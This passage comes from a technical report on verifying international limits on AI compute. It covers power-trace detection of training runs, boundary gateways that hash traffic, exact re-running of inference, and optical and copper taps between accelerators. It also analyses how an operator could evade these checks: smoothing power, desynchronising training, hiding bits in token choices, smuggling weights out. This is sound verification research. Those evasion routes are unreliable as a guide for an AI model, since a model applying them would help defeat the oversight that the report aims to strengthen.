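All of these results depend on simulated power. Ko and Zhu had no public measurements from the newest AI data centres when they built their model in 2025, and Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their inference model against measured traces. They did record training on a single A100, but the rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4%. A single card can't reproduce the deep pulses, because they come from many accelerators waiting for each other.

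Evidence from 2026 supports the basic idea. Ardestani and colleagues report that when one training job uses most of the GPUs in a cluster, the pulses add up to substantial swings in the data centre's total power. Cheerla describes a year of fast grid measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which power swings that had looked like a stability problem turned out to be data-centre load switching up and down at about 0.40 Hz. So a rhythm of this kind can still be detected on the grid, despite the power supplies and cooling. Cheerla does not say that the load was training, so the record can't be used to measure a detection rate.

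The speed of the rhythm is a bigger problem for the model. The tracker searches for steps lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of H100 training in which the swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Steps in one of Tencent's large jobs normally took 30 seconds, and the probable training job at Princeton had a seven-second cycle. Both jobs usually step too slowly for the tracker as Kimpson and colleagues set it up.

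Slow runs might still be detectable. A square wave also contains faster components at multiples of its main frequency, so a seven-second cycle has some at 0.43 and 0.57 Hz, inside the search range. Each training step may also contain several shorter pauses. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes training loads with a second rhythm of 5–30 Hz during the high-power phase, which a faster meter might pick up. Nobody has tested whether the tracker would find these weaker signals.

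The verifier could instead search lower frequencies with longer frames. The slowest rhythm in the current search range completes about five cycles in a frame. A frame would have to last about 144 seconds to fit as many 30-second steps, and 36 overlapping frames would take 44 minutes. That wait is reasonable for a run that lasts weeks, but the verifier would get fewer separate results each day, and drift within a frame would blur the rhythm more.

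The depth of the pulse is uncertain too. Ko and Zhu assume a drop of about 30%, while *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes site power falling within seconds from nearly full to an idle level of 20–25%. Deeper pulses should be easier to detect. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides open, high-resolution power traces from GPUs doing fine-tuning and inference. Researchers could use these to check whether real inference has as little rhythm as the model assumes, though they would still have to estimate the combined power draw of thousands of GPUs.

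Grid operators may also be able to look for a training run spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the power variation at several substations follows a single shared pattern. For three equally variable substations, the share is about a third if their loads fluctuate independently and nearly 100% if they rise and fall together. The method needs no examples of training runs, but anything else that makes the sites' power use vary together would also raise the share.

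### Smoothing the power

Grid companies have begun to limit the pulse. Southern Company, an American utility group, limits each large site's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that the pulse from a run on 100,000 H100s would have a main component of 24.9 megawatts. At that rate, any run on more than about 40,000 of these chips would have to reduce its pulse. A meter could still detect a run that complied, because a 10-megawatt swing is 10% of the power at a 100-megawatt site.

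Meta has gone much further, with software that runs pointless calculations on the GPUs to keep their power high while they wait for each other. This extra work draws up to 800 watts per GPU, and the software reduces it when it competes with training. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%. An engineer can turn it on with a single setting.

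This is probably the most serious challenge to the claim that hiding a run takes a lot of extra resources. The best disguise in the simulations nearly doubled the computation needed, while Meta's software reduces speed by a few percent and uses some extra electricity, and an operator can openly justify it as protection for the grid. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who fills in the pauses, and the tracker still detected every run. But their simulated power varied at random from step to step, which may have given the tracker a signal to follow. Someone needs to test the tracker on power readings from a site that uses software like Meta's.

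Moving the meter would not help against such software, since the GPUs themselves draw steadier power. It would help against energy storage, which charges during the pauses and discharges while the GPUs compute. Suppose a run peaks at 100 megawatts and drops by 30 megawatts for the last 0.35 seconds of each one-second step. To make the load perfectly flat, the store must absorb

30 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 6.8 megajoules

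in each pause, or about 1.9 kilowatt-hours. That is very little energy, but the equipment has to handle nearly 20 megawatts and go through 86,400 cycles a day. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) warns that repeated charging and discharging wears out batteries. It proposes staggering several training jobs so that their pulses partly cancel, which needs no storage but would do little for a site with one dominant run.

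How the verifier can deal with energy storage depends on where the storage is. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) puts it at the grid connection, so a second meter between the storage and the accelerators would still record the pulse. A meter on the storage itself would also record it, because the storage has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of training. *EasyRider* puts the storage in each rack. The verifier would then need a meter inside every rack, which is much less simple than measuring a whole site.

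### Rhythm without training, and training without rhythm

An alarm shows that something at the site repeats the way training does. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar pattern, including a repeating non-AI program, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a training program that discards every update. They gave the tracker's score and other measurements to three classifiers, and each classifier labelled at least 97% of each load's traces as training. No analysis of the same readings could fix this completely, because two loads with identical power traces must get the same label.

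False alarms of this kind could easily occur at an honest inference site. Some operators process prompts on a separate group of servers, and many run large batches of inference offline, for example to evaluate a model. Both practices can repeat the same computation and data transfer at regular intervals, and the simulated inference includes neither.

The hardware can also produce a rhythm, as the A100's power management does at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varies. Across 10,000 independent cards, this rhythm should grow only about 100 times, while a synchronous training pulse grows 10,000 times, so the hardware rhythm matters less at a large site. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of known false signals from their instruments, and a verifier could do the same for each site. But an operator who knew the list could shift its training rhythm to a listed frequency. Dominion's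 0.40 Hz rhythm would fall within the A100's range, so a careless verifier might mistake a real training run for a hardware effect.

Training that doesn't synchronise all its accelerators is harder still to detect. If an operator divided a run into 100 groups that exchanged gradients at unrelated times, their combined pulse would be only about 10 times one group's pulse, instead of 100 times if they were synchronised. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run with a loose, slipping rhythm, and their three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of its traces. They didn't include training with no common step. For such a run, the verifier could still compare the site's total energy with its declared work, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that this comparison could miss a lot of hidden computation.

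## Recording traffic at the data centre boundary

A hidden training run may leave no clear trace in a site's power use, but the operator still wants to use what it produces, usually a set of weights or a model's answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the data that leave the site. They designed a gateway for every link between a data centre and the outside world, including links to the company's other sites. The gateway hashes all the data that pass through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and may later have to show that they came from declared work.

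### A packet's path through the gateway

Data cross a network in packets, each with a header, which holds addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which holds the content. Customers' requests usually arrive encrypted, and equipment at the edge of the site decrypts them. The gateway sits just after this equipment, so it can hash readable content. If traffic stays encrypted inside the site, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the operator stores the keys for later checks.

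An answer on its way to a customer goes through four steps:

1. **Cleaning.** Some header fields can take almost any value, so a sender could hide information in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, or with zeros if they are only padding. It remembers the original values, which takes about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.
2. **Re-timing.** The moment a packet leaves can also carry information. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
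3. **Hashing.** A processor computes one hash for the payloads of a fixed number of packets.
4. **Delivery.** The packets continue to the customer, while the hash goes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The operator stores the payloads and notes which answers each hash covers.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier asks about the first hash, the operator has to produce both prompts and the matching parts of both answers. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat in each check.

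### How each side checks the device

Two rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip. Naci Cankaya, the gateway's lead author, writes in the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The gateway therefore uses processors that only one side trusts and lets the other side check what those processors send. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, make this possible because they contain no electronics and are easy to inspect.

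| Possible cheating | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Either side chooses "random" numbers that carry a message | Each side commits to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two |
| The verifier's hash processor sends secrets instead of hashes | The operator receives a copy of the signal and recomputes every hash from its own data |
| The hash processor signals through the timing or quality of its light | The operator's equipment converts the hashes to electrical form and sends them on as a new light signal |
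| The operator's equipment changes the hashes | The verifier's processor receives a copy of the new signal and compares it with the original |

The random numbers are safe if at least one side is honest. For example, if the operator commits to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the gateway compares them digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. Neither side can control the result without knowing the other's number in advance.

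The hashes could still leak information, because the verifier could hash likely answers and look for a match. If a hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, about 200,000 guesses would be enough to try every token in the vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 or more packets together would prevent this.

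### Checking a sample

The verifier only needs to check a random sample of the records. It picks hashes and asks the operator for the matching data. A secure facility then runs the declared model on the recorded prompts and compares the results with the recorded answers. Shavit's weight snapshots also combine early hashes with later inspection.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

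1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). For a given share of false records, this chance does not depend on the size of the site.

This means checks take little computation at large sites, but a small share of a large site's records can be a lot of data. A site that sends a million tokens a second, with 150 tokens per hash, creates 576 million records a day. If one in a million were false, there would be 576 false records a day, and checking 3,200 records would have a 0.3% chance of finding one. With 3,200 new checks every day, the chance would reach 69% after a year.

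The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If re-running the work exposed only half of the false records checked, the chance of catching the operator in the first example would fall from 96% to 80%.

### Storage, delay and cost

Services that stream answers often put each token in a standard message of about 200 characters, or 200 bytes. For a million output tokens a second, the operator has to store

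1,000,000 × 200 × 86,400 ≈ 17 terabytes a day

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a site with 100,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. The table compares their figures with those for the smaller example, using their price of €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive.

| | One million tokens a second | 200 million tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's data per day | 17 TB | 3.5 PB |
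| Operator's data per year | 6.3 PB | 1,260 PB |
| Hard drives for one year of data | About €110,000 | About €22.5 million |
| Verifier's hashes per year, one per token | 1 PB | 200 PB |
| Verifier's hashes per year, one per 150 tokens | 6.7 TB | 1.3 PB |

They estimate that the drives would cost less than 1% as much as such a data centre. This excludes electricity, backup copies and the servers to hold the drives. But 200 bytes per token is very wasteful, and compression or more compact messages could greatly reduce the total.

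The rest of the traffic, such as file transfers, software updates and engineers' remote sessions, is a bigger uncertainty. Cankaya's working draft lists the make-up of this traffic as an open question and says an earlier cost estimate depends on total traffic being no more than about 100 times the traffic from answers. Storing 100 times the data in the right-hand column would cost about €2.25 billion in drives alone for each year of data.

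The gateway should add little delay before re-timing, because both sides prepare the random numbers in advance. Cankaya and colleagues expect re-timing to add 10 to 100 milliseconds. GPUs can keep working while packets wait, so the site should not lose computing capacity. A person reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay, but a program that makes 1,000 requests one after another would take 10 to 100 seconds longer.

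The hardware looks affordable. The 100,000-GPU site would send about 320 gigabits a second, and published circuit designs could hash that traffic using about an eighth of a reconfigurable chip that costs around $4,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Why re-running a model leaves a margin

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a recorded starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a second run should give the same answer, but tiny rounding differences can change it.

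Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they also add numbers in different orders, depending partly on how many requests they process together. The resulting differences rarely change which token the model chooses unless two possible tokens are almost tied.

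A verifier who allows for honest rounding differences has to accept more than one token at some positions, and a dishonest operator could use the choice between them to hide information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information can be hidden this way. The paper is about attackers who steal weights through a compromised inference server, but the same limit applies to an operator hiding its own results.

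Their verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in a single forward pass, which gives the probabilities at every position at once. This uses the hardware about three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer again token by token. The verifier then uses the seed to work out which tokens honest rounding could have produced. The hidden information in an answer cannot exceed

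Σ log₂(number of acceptable tokens at each position)

A token position can carry hidden information only if the verifier would accept more than one token there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit. If the verifier accepted any of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model in the tests, each position could carry about 17 bits.

In the experiments, rounding left the next token undecided at only about 2% of positions. For the Qwen model, the verifier limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or just under 0.1 bits per token, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. That rate applies to single tokens, so an honest 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag if the errors were independent. Rinberg and colleagues leave the rule for combining flags to whoever runs the system. They used ordinary chat prompts and warn that an attacker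 could look for prompts with more undecided positions.

Even a small margin adds up at a large site. Cankaya and colleagues apply 0.1 bits per token to 200,000 GPUs producing 400 million tokens a second:

400,000,000 × 0.1 = 40 megabits per second

At that rate, the operator could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the operator manipulates every answer. At a million tokens a second, sending out the same model would take about two and a half years. Approximate checks could therefore protect a small site reasonably well, but a frontier operator needs stricter ones.

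### Making the second run exact

Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information about the first run. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when they used the same GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and number of requests in the batch. The content of the other requests made no difference. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, because these programs add numbers in whatever order they become available.

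Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs. The operator would need to record only one extra number per forward pass, the batch size. This is much less intrusive than forcing every GPU to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, which reduced throughput by about 20% in one earlier system. DeepSeek has since claimed minimal overhead for its own version.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier wouldn't need the same hardware. It predicted results from four types of NVIDIA GPU. Most tests covered separate parts of a model with 4 billion weights, but one covered a complete forward pass.

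This is good evidence that exact checks are possible, but it falls well short of showing that they are practical for frontier inference. The emulator must add numbers in exactly the same order as each program it reproduces, and a large developer may write many of its own programs and change them often. Cankaya also has not optimised the emulator for speed.

### Putting a limit on unexplained information

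*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, focuses mainly on verifying the remaining margin. Its design also isolates the operator's machines and records commitments, such as hashes, for all their encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks a random output, and the operator must show that permitted work on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

A standard measure from information theory shows how this can limit hidden information. If the repeated computation gives the recorded token a probability p, the unexplained information is

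−log₂ p bits

A token with a probability of 99% leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained, and one with a probability of 50% leaves one bit. The verifier could limit the unexplained bits for the whole site instead of requiring every answer to match exactly. Whether the limit is safe depends on how many tokens the site sends and what information the verifier wants to keep from leaving.

The proposal describes three ways to repeat the work without exposing the operator's secrets. The operator could repeat the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do so inside one that the operator controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

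Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, but proving only a sample of requests makes them more practical. Cankaya's working draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. A hundred such GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false.

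Those proofs use whole-number arithmetic, though, so they don't reproduce the GPU's rounding. Doing both at once is an unsolved problem.

### What the records prove

The gateway limits how much unexplained information can leave the site, but it does not directly show that no undeclared work took place. An operator could secretly train a model and leave the weights on a disk until the agreement ended, or somebody could carry the disk out of the building. Inspectors would have to prevent that by physical means.

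Large results are much easier to contain than small ones. Cankaya thinks limiting other physical channels, such as radio signals, to less than a kilobit per second is more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a 3,000-character report would take less than half a minute. The system is therefore better at stopping the spread of a secretly trained model than at stopping a state from asking that model a few important questions.

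The records can also help with compute accounting by giving the verifier an independent count of tokens, which energy readings don't provide. If a site can generate 200 million tokens a second but its records show only 120 million, 40% of its capacity is unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle or training a model, and the gateway's records don't show which. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that enough successful checks would show that the operator had no time or capacity for hidden work, but this is true only if the declared work uses nearly all of the cluster's capacity.

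Another 2026 proposal, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, aims to test for training more directly than a record of outgoing traffic would. It argues that inference naturally has a property called compartmentalization, which frontier training cannot have, and describes protocols for checking that a data centre's workloads have it.

### What the operator has to accept

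The gateway handles every packet, so if it failed without a backup, the site would lose its connection to customers. A clamp around a cable, by contrast, can fail without affecting the service. The operator would also have to keep a copy of all customer traffic for as long as the agreement required, which could conflict with promises to delete private conversations.

The number of hashes sent each hour also reveals how much traffic passed through, and so how busy the site is. Re-timing hides millisecond differences but leaves daily and weekly patterns visible.

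Isolation is probably a greater burden than the gateway. Every connection has to pass through monitored links, and Cankaya's working draft calls for continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Everyday administration is also a problem, because the verifier can't re-run an engineer's remote session the way it can re-run a model's answer. Either the agreement would have to restrict such traffic, or the verifier would have to accept some data it could not explain.

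The checks also need a facility that can handle prompts, answers and weights without exposing them. Cankaya proposes building it inside the operator's data centre, with at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the facility only if they agree. An ordinary GPU server can repeat the work, but it never receives the recorded answer and so can't copy it. The facility might take up only three racks, but it would need stricter protection than the rest of the site because even a few leaked bits could matter.

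A check can fail without any cheating. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash has clearly failed, but if the second run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration, a software bug or a hardware fault. Cankaya leaves the procedure for deciding between these causes to political negotiation. The procedure would have to be settled in advance, since an operator could otherwise dismiss real violations as faults.

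### What exists so far

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and network taps | In commercial use, including at stock exchanges |
| Cleaning headers and re-timing at 100 gigabits per second | Built and tested by researchers on a programmable switch that a single party trusts |
| Complete gateway with checks by both sides | Designed, with a Python simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second |
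| Approximate checks of model answers | Tested on four models with up to 30 billion weights |
| Exact checks on different hardware | Tested on a model with 4 billion weights |
| Isolated facility for confidential checks | Designed only |

The simulation handled about 1/8,000 of the traffic that the 100,000-GPU site would send. This is a poor guide to the final speed, because dedicated hardware is far faster than Python. A more important limitation is that security specialists have not yet tried to get information past a working gateway. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. That would be enough to test the checks between the two sides, but measuring how much ordinary traffic an operator can explain would require a real data centre.

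## Copying traffic between accelerators

With only a gateway at the data centre boundary, a verifier may be unable to tell whether some chips were idle or secretly training. Traffic between the accelerators could show which, because a large training run has to keep exchanging gradients. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) assesses whether network taps could copy this traffic without slowing the cluster. Based on calculations, with no experiments, it concludes that a verifier could copy a small random sample for roughly 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost, but mainly where the traffic travels through optical fibre. The busiest links in many new clusters are copper.

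### What the internal links carry

Operators usually have one internal network that connects accelerators to each other and another that connects servers to storage, though some sites combine the two. Most of the data on the accelerator network are tensors, which are large arrays of numbers.

| Traffic | Kind of work | Usual route | What a copy could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Training | Between groups of accelerators that each hold a copy of the model | That the cluster is training, and on what |
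| Activations (the results that one layer passes to the next) | Both | Between accelerators that hold different parts of a model, often in one rack | Which model is running |
| Cached context (stored results from processing a prompt) | Inference | From servers that process prompts to servers that generate answers | Which prompt and model the servers used |
| Datasets, model weights and checkpoints | Both | Between storage and servers | What the cluster loads and saves |

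Gradients are probably the most useful of these. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full set is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per gradient. Capturing even part of a set would be much more direct evidence of training than a regular pattern in power use.

Tensors also identify the work that produced them. A gradient depends on the current weights and on every example in the batch, and a slice of cached context can depend on tens of thousands of tokens. Two different jobs would almost never produce the same numbers, so the verifier could check a declared computation by repeating it and comparing the results.

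The pattern of traffic is weaker evidence than its content. Scher and Thiergart note that both training and inference divide models between the chips in a server, so communication patterns within a server may not distinguish the two. The direction of traffic could help more when some chips hold a model's early layers and others hold its later ones, because inference then mostly sends activations forward, while training also sends gradients back. Scher and Thiergart suggest networking equipment that lets data flow only forward, but it would probably need a custom design, and they don't know how easily an operator could fool it.

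In theory, a perfect record at the boundary would make internal taps unnecessary, because instructions and results must cross that boundary. Cankaya treats internal taps as a second line of defence in case an operator smuggles information past the gateway. The taps could also catch a hidden training run in progress, even if the operator planned to leave the finished model on a disk.

### Dividing the light

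The simplest tap for optical fibre is a passive splitter like those in the boundary gateway. It adds almost no delay. It also can't change the data, which should reassure an operator worried that the verifier could use the tap to sabotage a training run.

An active tap receives the whole signal and transmits a new one. The boundary gateway has to work this way because it changes headers and timing. Between accelerators, a short delay or brief failure in an active tap could hold up thousands of chips.

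The drawback of a splitter is that the receiver at the far end gets less light. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

loss = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that remains)

The table compares the theoretical losses with the maximum losses for single-mode splitters in Precision Optical Technologies' *Terminal Access Points* (2023), a product datasheet.

| Split (live link/copy) | Live link, in theory | Copy, in theory | Live link, product limit | Copy, product limit |
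|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB | 4.0 dB | 4.0 dB |
| 80/20 | 0.97 dB | 7.0 dB | 1.7 dB | 8.3 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | 10.0 dB | 1.2 dB | 11.6 dB |

Whether a link can spare this light depends on its loss budget. For one common type of 400-gigabit link, the budget can be as low as 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light. Suppose such a link has 100 metres of fibre, which loses 0.04 dB, and four connections that lose 0.35 dB each:

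2.7 − 0.04 − (4 × 0.35) = 1.26 dB to spare

An even splitter loses at least 3 dB, which exceeds the budget. A 90/10 splitter joined directly to the fibre loses about 0.76 dB, including small losses in the splitter and at the joins, and leaves 0.5 dB of the budget. A product whose loss reached its 1.2 dB limit would leave almost nothing. Cankaya still considers 90/10 splitters feasible on these links, but prefers 95/5 where possible.

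Real equipment often does better than its official budget. *Network Performance*, a white paper from the tap maker Corning, reports tests of thirteen transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. With the light split evenly and half the rated length of fibre, every link worked with 4.3 to 9.1 dB to spare.

That is encouraging, but a large site has tens of thousands of transceivers, and their lasers weaken with age. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links received much less light than most. A further 0.5 dB loss would remove 11% of the light and make some of these links fail. If splitters made only one link in 1,000 unreliable, a site with 83,000 links would have 83 more unreliable links, any of which could interrupt a synchronised training run.

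### Reading the faint copy

The verifier's receiver has the opposite problem, since a 90/10 splitter gives it only a tenth of the light. A typical transmitter sends 1 to 2 milliwatts per lane, so the copy has 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. The best simple receiver that Cankaya found for this speed needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so the copy could be slightly too faint or nearly twice as bright as necessary.

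This calculation leaves out the light lost in the optical switch that would choose between links. The verifier would probably need a more sensitive kind of detector, which manufacturers already sell. The next generation of links, which doubles the speed per lane, needs about three times as much light, so the copy would almost certainly need amplification.

These figures are for single-mode fibre, which has a very narrow core. Many shorter links use multimode fibre because its transceivers are cheaper, but it has a tighter loss budget and no suitable amplifier. Cankaya considers passive taps impractical on multimode links. However, operators could replace the fibre and transceivers, and the industry is already moving to single-mode fibre. Google's newest TPU pods are also difficult to tap because they send light both ways along the same fibre, and separating the two directions loses more light.

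Some links also spread their data over several fibres. The 400-gigabit type in the example uses four in each direction, so a device that reads one fibre would collect only a quarter of the data. Cankaya lists this among the unsolved problems.

### Why copper is harder

Nobody can passively split a copper link at 224 gigabits per second, because the signal can lose up to 45 dB on the way, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its power. A tap has to reconstruct the digital signal before copying it.

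Copper works only over short distances. ICT Today (2026), a trade magazine, reports that copper cables in AI pods are usually under 2 metres long, or under 7 metres if they contain electronics. But much of the traffic stays within that range, because operators try to keep the chips that exchange the most data close together.

Cankaya describes two possible copper taps. One is a modified switch chip that copies some of the traffic passing through it to a monitoring port. It would add no delay and take up little space on the chip, but only the switch's manufacturer could build it, which for the fast links between NVIDIA's GPUs is NVIDIA.

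The other option is a modified retimer, a chip that cleans up a weakened signal and sends it on. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, and faster ones will probably add more. Retimer makers would also have to add an output for the copy. Cankaya expects either option to need at least a year of development before production.

The delay might be tolerable. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer needs two exchanges between GPUs to generate a token, and each exchange passes through two retimers:

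100 × 2 × 2 × 60 nanoseconds = 24 microseconds

If generating a token normally takes 20 milliseconds, the added delay slows it by 0.12%. Real exchanges can require several trips, so the slowdown could be several times higher. Dependence on a vendor looks like the bigger obstacle, especially for a state that doesn't trust the vendor's country.

The monitoring gap left by copper links is growing. NVIDIA's current design joins 72 GPUs with copper, and a planned one joins 576. Cankaya thinks a single rack of the planned design could train a model that counts as frontier today. That may be too pessimistic, because Barnett's estimate for such a run starts at 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU in the rack would have to do the work of about 17 of those, or the run would have to last much longer. Google's pods are a clearer problem, since they can contain more than 9,000 TPUs. A frontier run could finish inside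 one pod without sending any traffic over the tapped links between pods.

### Too much traffic to keep

NVIDIA's figure of 130 terabytes per second for 72 GPUs works out at 1.8 terabytes per second for each. At Meta's site, each GPU also has a back-end connection of 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. For all 83,000 GPUs, the capacities are

83,000 × 1.8 terabytes ≈ 150 petabytes per second inside the pods

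83,000 × 100 gigabytes = 8.3 petabytes per second on the back-end connections

Real traffic is lower than these maximums. But storing one second of back-end traffic at full speed would take about 300 of the €500 hard drives in the gateway estimate, costing nearly €150,000. Storing a full day of it would cost about €13 billion.

Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 H100s serving a language model sends about 0.77 gigabits per second across the boundary. Its links to other units can carry 204.8 terabits per second, about 270,000 times as much.

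Hashing the traffic between accelerators would save the verifier storage space, but the operator would have to keep the original data or recreate it exactly. Storage traffic is easier to handle because there is much less of it and the operator already keeps many of the files. Cankaya therefore proposes hashing all storage traffic but only sampling the traffic between accelerators.

To sample traffic, every link between units would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one of 256 links at a time to a recorder. In Cankaya's example, the verifier records 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 gigabits per second for each unit. At full load, that would produce 221 terabytes a day per unit and 173 petabytes a day for 200,000 GPUs, so the verifier would have to discard most samples quickly or take far fewer. Baker and colleagues also conclude that internal taps would need substantial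 random sampling, real-time processing or both.

### What a sample can miss

The chance that a random sample includes hidden traffic depends on how many links the traffic uses and for how long:

chance per sample = (links used / links monitored) × share of time in use

Suppose a hidden run uses four of 256 links for one second in every minute. Each sample then has a 0.026% chance of catching it, so the verifier needs about 17,700 independent samples for a 99% chance of detecting the run. That takes five hours at one sample a second, or 12 days at one a minute. Either would be soon enough for a run that lasts months.

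A single transfer is much easier to miss. Sending a one-terabyte model over one 400-gigabit link takes 20 seconds. If the verifier chose one of 256 links at random each second, it would have a 7.5% chance of recording any part of that transfer. Hashing all storage traffic would help if the model came from storage.

These calculations assume that the operator can't predict which link the verifier will read. With a fixed rotation, the operator could send hidden data over the links not being read. Putting splitters on every link helps because reading the copy doesn't change the live signal. The sampling times should also be random, because samples taken at regular intervals could fall at the same point in each training step and miss the gradients.

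Concentrating samples on the busiest links would yield more data per sample, but an operator could then send traffic it wants to hide over the quiet ones. Sampling traffic between units cannot detect a job that runs entirely within one unit.

A captured tensor is useful only if the verifier can match it to declared work. Cankaya suggests that the operator label each tensor with its job, type, layer and training step, which would add very little traffic. The verifier could then repeat that part of the run from a stored checkpoint. If the label is false, the recomputed tensor should not match the captured one. Without labels, the verifier would have to search for the tensor among the enormous number that a run produces. Baker and colleagues consider the general problem of proving from captured data that a cluster ran only its declared code to be unsolved.

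A recomputed gradient may not match the hash of the original because of rounding differences, so the recorder may have to keep the tensor itself. Gradients and activations can reveal a lot about a model and its data, so these samples would need the same secure facility as the boundary checks. An operator would have good reason to object to them leaving the site.

Encryption could make the samples unreadable. Most AI clusters don't encrypt traffic between accelerators, according to Cankaya, and an operator that does can usually hand over the keys later. Operators can't do this with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which hides the keys even from them. NVIDIA plans to extend the mode to more of its links.

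### What the taps would cost

Cankaya bases the costs on xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that this data centre, with 200,000 GPUs, cost $9.3 billion. At that rate, each 256-GPU unit is worth about $12 million.

| Place | What the taps record | Estimated cost of parts | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | All traffic | $885,000 for the whole site | Just under 0.01% |
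| Storage network | Hashes of all traffic | $35,000–60,000 per unit | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between units | About 0.01% of traffic | $25,000 per unit | 0.2% |
| Links inside a unit | A random sample | Depends on how many transceivers need replacing | Up to 1.5% |

The boundary estimate leaves plenty of room for error. It starts from 600 gigabits per second of language-model output and allows for 100 times as much:

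(150 processing chips × $5,000) + (300 transceivers × $450) = $885,000

The storage estimate depends on traffic being light most of the time. Cankaya assumes that the links run at 6% of capacity on average and provides enough hashing hardware for 12%. The operator would have to avoid using every storage link at full speed at once. A storage network with only multimode fibre would also need new transceivers, which would raise the cost to about 0.6–0.75%.

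Between units, the optical switch accounts for $10,000–15,000 of the $25,000. Inside a unit, suitable transceivers would add about 0.1% if the operator chose them when ordering the cluster, or about 1% if it had to replace existing ones.

These are one author's estimates, and they cover only the cost of parts. They leave out the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the taps, as well as the secure facility and staff for checking samples. There seems to be no independent estimate of the total cost. Mauricio Baker, the RAND paper's lead author, contributed substantially to Cankaya's study, so the two are not fully independent. Still, even if the taps between units cost five times as much as Cankaya expects, they would make up only 1% of the data centre's cost.

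### Prototypes, supply and a simpler limit

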